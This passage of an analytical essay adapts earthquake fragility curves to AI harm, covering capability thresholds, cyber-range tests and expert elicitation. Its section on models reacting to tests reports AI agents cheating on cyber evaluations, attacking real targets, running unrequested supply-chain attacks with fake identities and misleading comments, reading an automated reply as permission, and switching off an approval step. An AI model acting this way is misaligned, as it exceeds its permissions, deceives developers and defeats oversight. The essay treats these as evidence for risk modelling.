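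Perplexity would probably fail the sufficiency test for an intensity measure. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite almost three years of progress between them, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of that progress came from training after the prediction stage, and perplexity doesn't measure those gains. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

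### Many sharp thresholds that look smooth

A portfolio of firms can have a smooth curve even if each firm has a sharp threshold. Suppose an AI system always breaks into a firm if its time horizon is longer than the number of hours an expert would need, and never does if its horizon is shorter. If these thresholds follow a lognormal distribution across firms with median $\theta$ and spread $\beta$, the share of firms that an attacker with horizon $x$ can enter follows the same formula as a fragility curve. With a median of 40 hours and $\beta$ = 1, an attacker with a 10-hour horizon can enter 83 of a thousand firms, rising to 244 at 20 hours, 500 at 40 hours and 756 at 80 hours.

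A smooth curve for many firms is therefore not evidence that extra capability adds a little risk at each one. This hardly matters to an insurer covering the whole portfolio as long as the firms' breaking points differ, but it matters a great deal when firms share a technology. If 400 of them use the same firewall, and a flaw in it takes 40 hours to find, their breaking points coincide and the portfolio's curve jumps by 40 percentage points at 40 hours.

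A modeller who doesn't know where a shared breaking point lies will still draw a smooth curve, because the curve represents the modeller's uncertainty. Suppose all thousand firms share one breaking point, and the modeller's uncertainty about it has the same median and spread as before. At 20 hours, the expected share of firms that attackers can enter is 24% in both cases. With separate breaking points, attackers enter about 244 firms, whereas with a shared one there is a 76% chance that they enter none and a 24% chance that they enter all thousand. The average loss is the same, but a catastrophe is much more likely when the breaking point is shared, as with a jailbreak that lets in every attacker.

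### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers write capability thresholds into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels that include High and Critical, with stronger safeguards required at higher levels. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

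Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached that level. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

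Murray and colleagues object that such frameworks set thresholds for capability instead of risk. The US aviation regulator sets a threshold for risk, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI developer could similarly choose a tolerable yearly loss, but it would need a damage curve to find the capability at which losses reach that level.

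Thresholds make sense even if the damage curve is smooth, because safeguards often have a fixed cost. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Suppose that a safeguard costs 10 million dollars a year and removes 90% of the loss in the ten-step example. It pays for itself once the yearly loss passes 11.1 million dollars, which happens when the chance per step passes 80.3%. The best decision changes abruptly at that point even though the risk rises smoothly.

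Competitors can also agree on a threshold in advance. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each successive capability threshold. It argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and says that OpenAI's pause in September hurt its competitive position. Pachocki's proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, but PYMNTS notes that he has not set a first limit or a date.

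The CB-2 threshold rests on the claim that a shortage of experts is what prevents new weapons. If that is true, a model that can't replace experts adds much less risk than one that can. The evidence on a later model, Mythos 5.2, quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, is mixed. Graders estimated that participants in a test would have needed 15 working days to produce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which may be more closely tied to the shortage of expertise. Anthropic left the model below CB-2. thezvi agrees with that decision but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what number would have changed it.

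The case against thresholds is that losses are not zero below them or constant above them. In the ten-step example, a model with a 79% chance of success per step falls just below the threshold, so it goes without the safeguard and causes losses of 9.5 million dollars a year. Models above the threshold have the safeguard and cause smaller losses, 1.2 million dollars a year at 81% per step and 6 million at 95%.

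Thresholds can hide differences between models. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports scores on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, of 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated High, and 42.4% for Astra and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, both rated Critical. A modeller who used OpenAI's levels as the intensity measure would treat Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as identical. Threshold definitions also change. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. After such changes, past models might need new ratings even though their capabilities had stayed the same.

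A loss model should therefore take the underlying scores as its input, and use the thresholds only to predict which safeguards a model will have. Crossing a threshold can even lower losses. In the example, losses fall from $11.1 million to $1.1 million when the safeguard starts. Someone who plotted losses against capability without recording the safeguard would see a sudden drop and might wrongly conclude that stronger models are safer.

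### When extra capability stops adding damage

Damage can saturate because the chance of success can't exceed 100% and a successful attack rarely destroys everything a firm has. In Georgiou's malware scenario, even a 30-day outage costs a mid-sized manufacturer only about 10% of its yearly gross margin. Once attempts nearly always succeed, more capability raises the loss only if it makes each success more costly or lets attackers reach more firms. When a benchmark saturates, by contrast, damage keeps rising after the score has stopped.

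Damage could also fall as capability rises, because defenders use the same models. On the lognormal curve with $\beta$ = 0.8, 19% of attempts succeed at half the median breaking point. If attempts become eight times as strong and firms do nothing, 96% succeed. If AI also helps firms find and repair flaws, 50% succeed when breaking points rise fourfold, and only 4% when they rise sixteenfold. In each case damage still rises with $x$. Higher breaking points move the curve to the right, and the decline appears only if the modeller plots damage against the general capability of AI.

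Timing matters as much as the final balance between attackers and defenders. If attackers get the new model at the start of the year and firms need three months to finish repairs, 96% of attempts succeed for three months and 4% for the other nine. The average for the year is 27%, worse than the original 19%, even though defenders gain more in the end.

The evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more is mixed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. He says that each round of repairs with successive Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs. That would favour defenders, because attackers would eventually run out of flaws. But he adds that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discoveries of Mythos 5.1, so a stronger model isn't close to running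 out of bugs to find.

Developers also try to give defenders a head start. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI released the model first to a small group of vetted customers. The company's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of many companies' servers. Criminals who obtained a similar model before defenders did could find the same flaws.

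### Testing the lognormal curve against earthquakes

Earthquake engineers can check the shape of a curve because they can simulate as many earthquakes as they like. Mai, Konakli and Sudret (2017), in *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations*, subjected a computer model of a three-storey steel frame to 20,000 artificial ground motions. They estimated the chance that the frame would exceed each of three drift limits, using two methods that assume no shape. One method takes the motions close to a given intensity, scales them slightly to match it and counts how often the frame exceeds the limit. The other smooths the data points into a probability density and calculates the chance from that. The two methods gave almost exactly the same results, so the team used them as the reference.

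They compared this reference with lognormal curves fitted in two ways. Maximum likelihood uses only whether each motion exceeded the limit, and picks the $\theta$ and $\beta$ that make those outcomes most probable. The regression method uses the same straight-line fit on logarithmic scales that defines efficiency, with a single $\beta$ for all limits. The table shows the median $\theta$ in terms of peak ground acceleration.

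| Drift limit | No assumed shape | Lognormal, maximum likelihood | Lognormal, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.36 g | 0.35 g | 0.37 g |
| 1.5% | 1.08 g | 1.10 g | 0.87 g |
| 2.5% | 1.82 g | 1.76 g | 1.55 g |

All the methods agreed for light damage. For heavier damage, the regression put the median 15% to 19% too low and so overstated the chance of damage. With spectral acceleration, it overstated the chance at the middle limit and understated it at the highest, although the fitted lines accounted for 98% and 79% of the variation in the two ranges of the data. The regression assumes that the scatter is normal on a logarithmic scale and equally wide at every intensity, and neither was true. A good overall fit therefore didn't guarantee an accurate fragility curve, so judging an AI measure by its efficiency alone could be misleading.

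In an earlier version of the study, *Assessment of the lognormality assumption of seismic fragility curves using non-parametric representations*, Sudret, Mai and Konakli (2014) concluded that lognormal curves differ significantly from the reference. In 2017 the team found that accuracy depended most on the fitting method, and that maximum likelihood came fairly close in most cases. Maximum likelihood also did better in a second test, on a concrete bridge column and 531 real earthquake records, when the intensity measure was specific to the structure. With peak ground acceleration, both lognormal curves differed from the reference, and the gaps tended to grow with stronger shaking and larger drift limits.

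Data are also scarcest for severe damage. Even with 20,000 motions, the statistical uncertainty in the median peak acceleration rose from less than 0.1% at the lowest drift limit to about 4% at the middle one and 11% at the highest.

The example of the thousand firms shows how much the choice of curve can affect loss estimates. Suppose a modeller has claims only from the storms with gusts of 30 and 45 m/s, which destroyed 2% and 15% of the value they reached. A power law with an exponent of about 5 and a lognormal curve with a median of 68 m/s both pass exactly through these two points. At 60 m/s, the power law gives a damage ratio of 63% and the lognormal gives 38%, while the true value is 41%. For the worst storm, which reaches 800 firms, the power law gives a loss of $5.0 billion and the lognormal gives $3.0 billion, while the true loss is $3.28 billion.

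A modeller of AI harm would be in the same position with far fewer records, and couldn't count outcomes in narrow bands of intensity as Mai and colleagues did. Experts' estimates at several capability levels, or trials at several doses, could rule out some curve shapes. Until such evidence exists, the modeller can fit several shapes to the same incidents and report the loss each gives for the strongest attempts. The range of these losses shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of formula.

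## Why engineering tests cannot supply the curve

Engineers can choose between curve shapes for buildings because they can cause damage on purpose or inspect it after a real event. Mai and colleagues sort fragility curves by whether their data come from computer models of structures, surveys of damaged buildings, panels of experts, or a mixture of these. Tests on physical specimens support the computer models.

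### How engineers produce a building's curve

A shake table is a platform that hydraulic rams move to replay a recorded earthquake under a structure. Engineers put a wall, a frame or sometimes a whole house on it and shake it harder and harder until something breaks. Specimens are expensive and usually break only once, so engineers use many of these tests to check a computer model, which they can then use to simulate failure repeatedly.

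In a wind tunnel, engineers blow air over a small model of a building and measure the pressure $p$ at many points on its surface:

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,v^{2}\,C_p$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of air, $v$ the wind speed and $C_p$ a coefficient for that point and wind direction. For buildings with sharp edges the coefficient hardly changes with speed, so engineers can use a test in a modest wind to predict the pressure in a hurricane. Increasing the gust speed from 45 to 60 m/s raises the pressure by 78%.

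An engineer simulates collapse by multiplying a recorded ground motion by larger and larger factors until the model building falls down, then repeating this with other records. Suppose five records make it collapse at 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 g. The median $\theta$ of the lognormal curve is the exponential of the average logarithm, 0.98 g, and $\beta$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, 0.38. Scaling can bias the result, as it did in Baker and Cornell's study of epsilon, and Mai and colleagues explain that the bias tends to grow as the factor moves away from 1.

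After an earthquake, inspectors place each building in a damage state, and analysts estimate the shaking at each address. These surveys cover real buildings, but the strongest shaking is rare, so they provide the least data where losses are largest. The Actuary warns that observations can be incomplete or contaminated, and suggests that a good physical model may be as valuable as records of real events.

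### What a tester would have to hold fixed

These methods rely on five conditions. The table compares how well each condition would hold if a tester tried to measure AI harm in a copy of a software system, in a firm, and in a population of people.

| Condition | Software system | Firm | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| The load doesn't adapt | Fails for an AI attacker, holds for an outage | Fails for an AI attacker, holds for an outage | Fails, because fraudsters drop a message that doesn't work |
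| Specimens represent the stock | Holds for identical copies with the same settings | Fails, because staff, controls and suppliers differ | Holds roughly for a random sample, less well for volunteers |
| The tester can repeat the test | Holds, because the tester can restore the copy | Holds in part, because staff remember the last drill | Holds in part, because people learn to recognise a trick |
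| The physics stays fixed | Holds until the next update | Holds until the firm changes its staff, software or permissions | Holds for the human body, fails for habits and trust |
| Intensity can rise safely until failure | Holds if the tester can isolate the copy | Holds until the test interrupts business | Fails for any serious harm |

Software is in one respect a better test specimen than a building. Brick houses of the same type differ in mortar and workmanship, but copies of the same firewall version are identical, so a tester who breaks one has learnt how to break every copy with the same settings. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the FrontierCyber tests, in which models attack current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did much better than an earlier model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top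 category, Elite.

Testers can send people harmless fake messages and count the replies, but they cannot intensify the attack until people lose their savings or fall ill. Trials in which volunteers attempt a harmful task with and without AI, covered in a later section, measure how much AI helps an attacker rather than how much harm the public suffers.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The closest AI equivalent of a shake table is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack. AISI built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 computers, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

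Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs.

Ten runs of each version give only an imprecise success rate. The 95% interval is 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the later one. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The number of steps completed is more informative. The first version's seven unfinished runs stopped after about 18 steps on average, and an intruder who got that far into a real firm might already be able to copy its data. A modeller could treat groups of steps as damage states, like slight or extensive damage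 to a building, but would need a loss for each state. The test can't provide those losses because the simulated company has no revenue or customers.

AISI can raise the load on a fixed target network by giving a model more tokens. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. This is similar to shaking one frame with stronger motions, and it measures how strong an attack each model can mount on that network. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. They also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

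More runs on the same network wouldn't show how much firms differ. Suppose a model can always break into half of all firms and never into the other half. Every run on one firm's network would then have the same result, while one run on each of ten randomly chosen networks would give about five successes. A single specimen doesn't show earthquake engineers how much similar buildings differ either, but they have estimates of this, such as OpenQuake's figure of 0.30 for the part of $\beta$ due to those differences. A modeller of AI harm would need a similar figure for firms.

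According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some sceptics note that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, so a quiet period soon after a release is weak evidence that the tool is safe. Still, the sceptics' point is a good reason not to infer losses from test results.

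### All runs or none

AISI's next ranges were harder. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, covers a network called Zero Energy that has no planted route to compromise. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

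GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These results locate the network's breaking point between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but they can't determine how steep the curve is. A maximum-likelihood fit maximises the likelihood

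$$L(\theta,\beta) = \prod_i P_i^{\,y_i}\,(1-P_i)^{1-y_i}$$

where $P_i$ is the curve's probability of success in run $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. When every run below some intensity fails and every run above it succeeds, a step function anywhere in the gap gives a likelihood of 1, the highest possible value. The estimate of $\beta$ is therefore zero, however gradual the true curve may be. For fitting a curve, 3 successes in 10 and 6 in 10 are more useful than none and 12 in 12.

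The comparison also shows the risk of scaling up weaker attacks, as engineers do with ground motions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A modeller who extrapolated from GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts would probably have missed it.

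AISI attached many caveats. It disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI turned off one of Windows' defences against stolen credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems also lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards. A router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI described this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

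Other omissions made the target harder to break into than a typical firm. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and none of the old, neglected systems that companies accumulate. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks unaided, though he doesn't regard the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. That share is one point on a fragility curve, and so far it is based on his judgement.

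### Models that react to the test

A recorded ground motion stays the same whatever stands on the shake table, but an AI model can respond to the test itself. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that AISI found every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests by taking prohibited or out-of-scope actions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. A run with cheating measures the model's skill at avoiding the target, and a tester who didn't notice the cheating would record it as damage to the target.

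Cheating can also make a test dangerous. In an exercise with two ranges, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, and some agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools and work more like human attackers, according to OpenAI, but had not explicitly told them how they could and couldn't use it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 documented actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI kept the internet off for Zero Energy, which made the test safer but less like a real attack.

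AISI separately tested for unrequested attacks in September 2026, using only simulated targets. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other systems depend on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

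Here AISI measured how often a model starts and completes an attack that nobody requested, which is closer to an event rate than to the strength of an attempt. The rate depends on the set-up. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local systems, Astra completed attacks only occasionally. In many runs Astra asked for permission and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. It considers the main limitation to be that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently.

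OpenAI's own simulation of agents at work ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Suppose 100 firms each give an agent 1,000 tasks a year. If Sol did as many tasks as Astra in the simulation, these results imply about 63 serious actions a year with Astra and 135 with Sol. AISI's rates would imply 29,200 and 6,300 for those 100,000 tasks. AISI built its scenario to draw out one kind of attack, so its rates don't estimate what would happen in ordinary work. OpenAI's rates are also limited, because its tasks were simulated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

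### Earthquake curves that began with judgement

Someone who wants an AI damage curve now could reply that earthquake engineers didn't wait for perfect tests either. In 1985 the Applied Technology Council, an American engineering organisation, published ATC-13, a study with damage tables for classes of Californian structures at different levels of Mercalli intensity. The numbers came from expert opinion because there was too little survey data.

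This is a good argument for starting with expert judgement, which the next section examines for AI. It gives less reason to expect the AI curve to improve in the same way, because earthquake engineers could later check their opinions against surveys and simulations of much the same kinds of building. Suppose experts put the share of damaged buildings at 20%, and the modeller gives that opinion the weight of 20 surveyed buildings. If a survey then finds damage in 30 of 100 buildings, the combined estimate is (4 + 30)/120, or 28%. After ten such surveys it is 29.8%, and the original opinion hardly affects it.

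Records of AI incidents lose value as models and defences change. If a record loses half its weight every year, 100 new incidents a year will never add up to the equivalent of more than 200 current ones. If it loses half its weight every four months, the same 100 incidents, arriving evenly through the year, will add up to the equivalent of at most about 67. The experts would have to repeat their estimates as the data went out of date, instead of making them once and then relying on surveys.

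### Parts that a firm can test

Engineering methods work best for the parts of the curve that don't depend on an adaptive attacker. A supplier outage is the simplest case. A firm can switch off its AI service for an hour, and later for a day, and record the sales it loses each time. The intensity is the number of hours without service. The firm can repeat the drill after it changes its procedures, but it would still have to extrapolate to a week-long outage, when backlogs may raise the hourly loss or staff may find ways to lower it.

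Firms can also time their repairs. Suppose a newly discovered flaw takes a firm $T$ days to repair, and attackers need an average of $m$ days to turn it into a working attack. If the attackers' time follows an exponential distribution, the chance that they are ready first is

$$P = 1 - e^{-T/m}$$

| Firm's repair time | Attackers need 10 days on average | Attackers need 1 day on average |
|---|---|---|
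| 30 days | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 3 days | 26% | 95% |
| 6 hours | 2.5% | 22% |

A firm that cuts its repair time from 30 days to 3 is no safer than before if AI makes attackers ten times as fast in the meantime. The firm can measure its repair time $T$, but the attackers' speed-up $m$ changes with the AI models. Haigh's advice to deal with flaws within hours instead of days fits the right-hand column.

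Recovery from backups is easier to test because restoring data takes about the same time whoever caused the damage. A drill might show that a firm needs 4 days with intact backups and 30 days without them. If attackers destroy the backups in 30% of cases, the average outage is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 30, or 11.8 days. Drills can measure the two recovery times, but the 30% depends on the attackers and would have to come from incidents or judgement.

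Limits on an agent's permissions need to be tested with a capable agent, since a review of the settings can miss errors. AISI's router error went unnoticed through five months of work and an outside design review. A firm could give its agent a payment limit of $10,000 and set it tasks that give it a reason to pay more. If the agent never breaks the limit in $n$ independent trials, the firm can be 95% confident that the true chance of a breach per trial is below about $3/n$, which is about 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000. These bounds apply only to that model and those tasks. The trials should also include chances for the agent to change its own limits, because Socket describes an agent that enabled every available action and switched off the approval step. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench benchmark tests whether agents can break out of containers, the isolated environments in which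 developers often run them.

Testers could also get closer to a full fragility curve by varying the network. Ten runs on each of 30 networks would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. Building 30 networks would cost far more, so testers would probably change details of one design, such as how recently it was patched, its passwords, and whether someone responds to alerts. AISI plans to add a starting position outside the network in the next version of Zero Energy, which would help testers measure the chance of getting in separately from the chance of spreading.

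The settings would then have to match real firms. Suppose 100 of the thousand firms have weak passwords, 500 have repairs that are a month old, and 400 have neither problem. If a model breaks into 100%, 60% and 10% of the networks in these groups, it could enter 440 of the thousand firms. Repeating the runs with weaker and stronger models would trace the curve, as long as some results fell between total failure and total success.

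## Curves drawn from expert judgement

AI researchers collect expert opinions because data are scarce, as the engineers behind the Californian damage tables did. They use expert elicitation, a formal procedure for gathering and combining experts' estimates and the uncertainty in them. Many use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, learn what the others estimated and why, and then estimate again. The cyber study that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 is the closest thing to an AI damage function, because it relates yearly losses in dollars to a scale of AI capability.

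### Nine attacks and four factors

The team defined each attack by its attacker, target and method. They rated attackers on an existing five-level scale, from amateurs (1) to the most capable states (5). The team kept the combinations that were realistic, common in past data and likely to get worse with AI, and dropped near-duplicates. The last column of the table compares the estimated loss given the best AI of October 2025 with the loss if attackers gained nothing from AI.

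| Scenario | Attacker level | Estimated loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Rises most |
| Data theft using purchased passwords | 2 | Rises |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | 2 | Rises |
| Flooding a firm's systems with traffic | 3 | Rises |
| Ransomware against a small firm | 3 | Rises |
| Ransomware against a large firm | 3 | Falls |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Rises |
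| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Rises |
| Espionage by a state | 5 | Falls |

For each scenario, the expected yearly loss is

$$\text{loss}(B) = N(B)\; A(B)\; \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)\; H(B)$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts each makes in a year and $H$ the damage per success. The product is the chance of success. It runs over the steps of the attack, which come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 things intruders do, such as gaining access or moving through a network. Experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded.

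$B$ takes the place of gust speed. It is the hardest benchmark task that the attackers' AI can solve, on a scale of five tasks from Cybench and five from BountyBench. Each factor depends on only one of the two benchmarks. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had language models rank its tasks in four ways, merged the rankings and asked a cybersecurity expert to check some of them.

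The curve has five points on each scale, and the distances between them have no units. The top point, which the team calls saturation, describes an AI that can solve every task. Ordinary frontier models may now have reached that point on the Cybench scale, and the curve doesn't extend to stronger models.

### Fifty estimates from each expert

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware against a small firm, which has ten factors. With five capability levels per factor, each expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, and written reasons. Forecasters with strong track records then led an online discussion, and the experts estimated again. Two rounds from nine experts come to 3,600 numbers. The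 team saved some work by not asking about factors that were already at least 85% likely without AI.

To combine the answers, the team fitted a probability distribution to each one and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the loss many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run draws every factor from the same expert's distributions, so one expert's pessimistic answers stay together. The runs together give a distribution of possible losses in which each expert has equal weight.

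For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a PERT distribution, whose mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lower and upper limits and $m$ is the most likely value. (The team adjusted the limits to match the confidence that each expert stated.) This formula partly explains why AI appears to reduce the loss in two scenarios. Suppose the estimate without AI runs from 1 to 30 million dollars, with 2 million most likely, so the mean is 6.5 million. An estimator who thinks AI makes things worse might give 3 million as most likely, with limits of 2 and 5 million. The mean is then 3.2 million. The best guess has risen by half, but the mean has fallen by half because the estimator left out the extreme losses.

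Murray and colleagues saw this pattern in the estimates for the two scenarios. The estimators also reasoned that AI tools of the time would mislead or slow skilled attackers. This effect may be real, but the narrower range is probably an artefact.

### Sorting the factors into modules

Attackers and attempts make up the event rate and belong to the hazard module. Damage per success combines vulnerability with exposure because it is measured in money, not as a share of the firm's value. The chance of success lies between hazard and vulnerability. Each scenario fixes the type of attacker and target, so plotting this chance against $B$ gives something close to a fragility curve. The difference is that the horizontal axis describes the attacker's AI instead of the force of the attempt that reaches the firm.

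Here is an invented set of estimates for the thousand mid-sized firms:

| Factor | Module | No AI | Saturation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Hazard | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | Hazard | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Chance of success | Hazard and vulnerability | 5% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Damage per success | Vulnerability and exposure | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Yearly loss | | $2.5 million | $28.8 million | 11.5 |

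Moderate increases in four factors multiply into a large overall increase. Murray and colleagues calculate each factor's share of the increase from the logarithm of its ratio. In this example, the chance of success accounts for 45% of the increase, attackers for 28%, attempts for 19% and damage for 7%. In their own results, no factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor.

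An insurer needs this breakdown as well as the total. At saturation the firms suffer 48 successful attacks a year, averaging $600,000 each. The policy from the storm example pays only the part of each loss above $1 million, so the insurer would pay nothing if every attack cost the average. A modeller who attributed the whole increase to the damage curve would expect the same total loss from 5 successful attacks at $5.76 million each, and would expect the insurer to pay $23.8 million.

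### Experts that are language models

Seven of the nine scenarios showed a higher loss with the AI of October 2025 than without it, and losses at saturation were significantly higher still. But the estimates for the eight scenarios that the human panel didn't cover came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering as five invented cybersecurity specialists. One human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values.

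Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. If three quantities that are multiplied together were each 70% too low, the resulting loss would be 2.7% of the human figure. The increase in total risk based on the human estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues conclude that simulated experts may systematically underestimate total risk.

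The curves also differed in shape. The humans' estimate of total risk rose steadily as the benchmark tasks got harder, while the simulated experts' estimate sometimes fell, even though the prompt told them that the AI could also solve all the easier tasks. The simulated experts may have given more weight to a task's relevance to the attack than to its difficulty, or judged difficulty more accurately than the team's ranking did. The humans' smooth curve isn't strong evidence either, because they saw all five tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give a higher number for each harder task.

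Later work on simulated experts is more encouraging, but it doesn't rule out systematic error in their estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between simulated panels' estimates and known benchmark results. Correlation doesn't detect a constant proportional error, so a panel whose estimates were always 70% too low would still correlate perfectly with the true values. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that language models scored better than the human crowd in a forecasting tournament but significantly worse than expert forecasters. Models have improved since, so that ranking may be out of date.

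*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends putting simulated experts through a structured process like the one used for humans. Murray and colleagues found that a second round didn't improve their simulated estimates, perhaps because the five personas were too similar to give each other much new information.

The team calls its numbers illustrative and advises against using them directly for decisions, though it thinks they may help in comparing risks. Its models also leave out defenders' responses. In 2026 Krys, a co-author, told critics in the discussion of the online post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that the reliance on two benchmarks was "probably the main limitation". He also said that some experts had found a task irrelevant to the step they were estimating. The team plans to add evidence from cyber ranges, records of what models did during tests,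 and incident trackers.

### The risk of an epidemic

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026. The table gives the median expert's answers.

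| Assumption about AI | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| It matches the best team of experts on a test of solving problems in virology experiments | 1.5% |
| It enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

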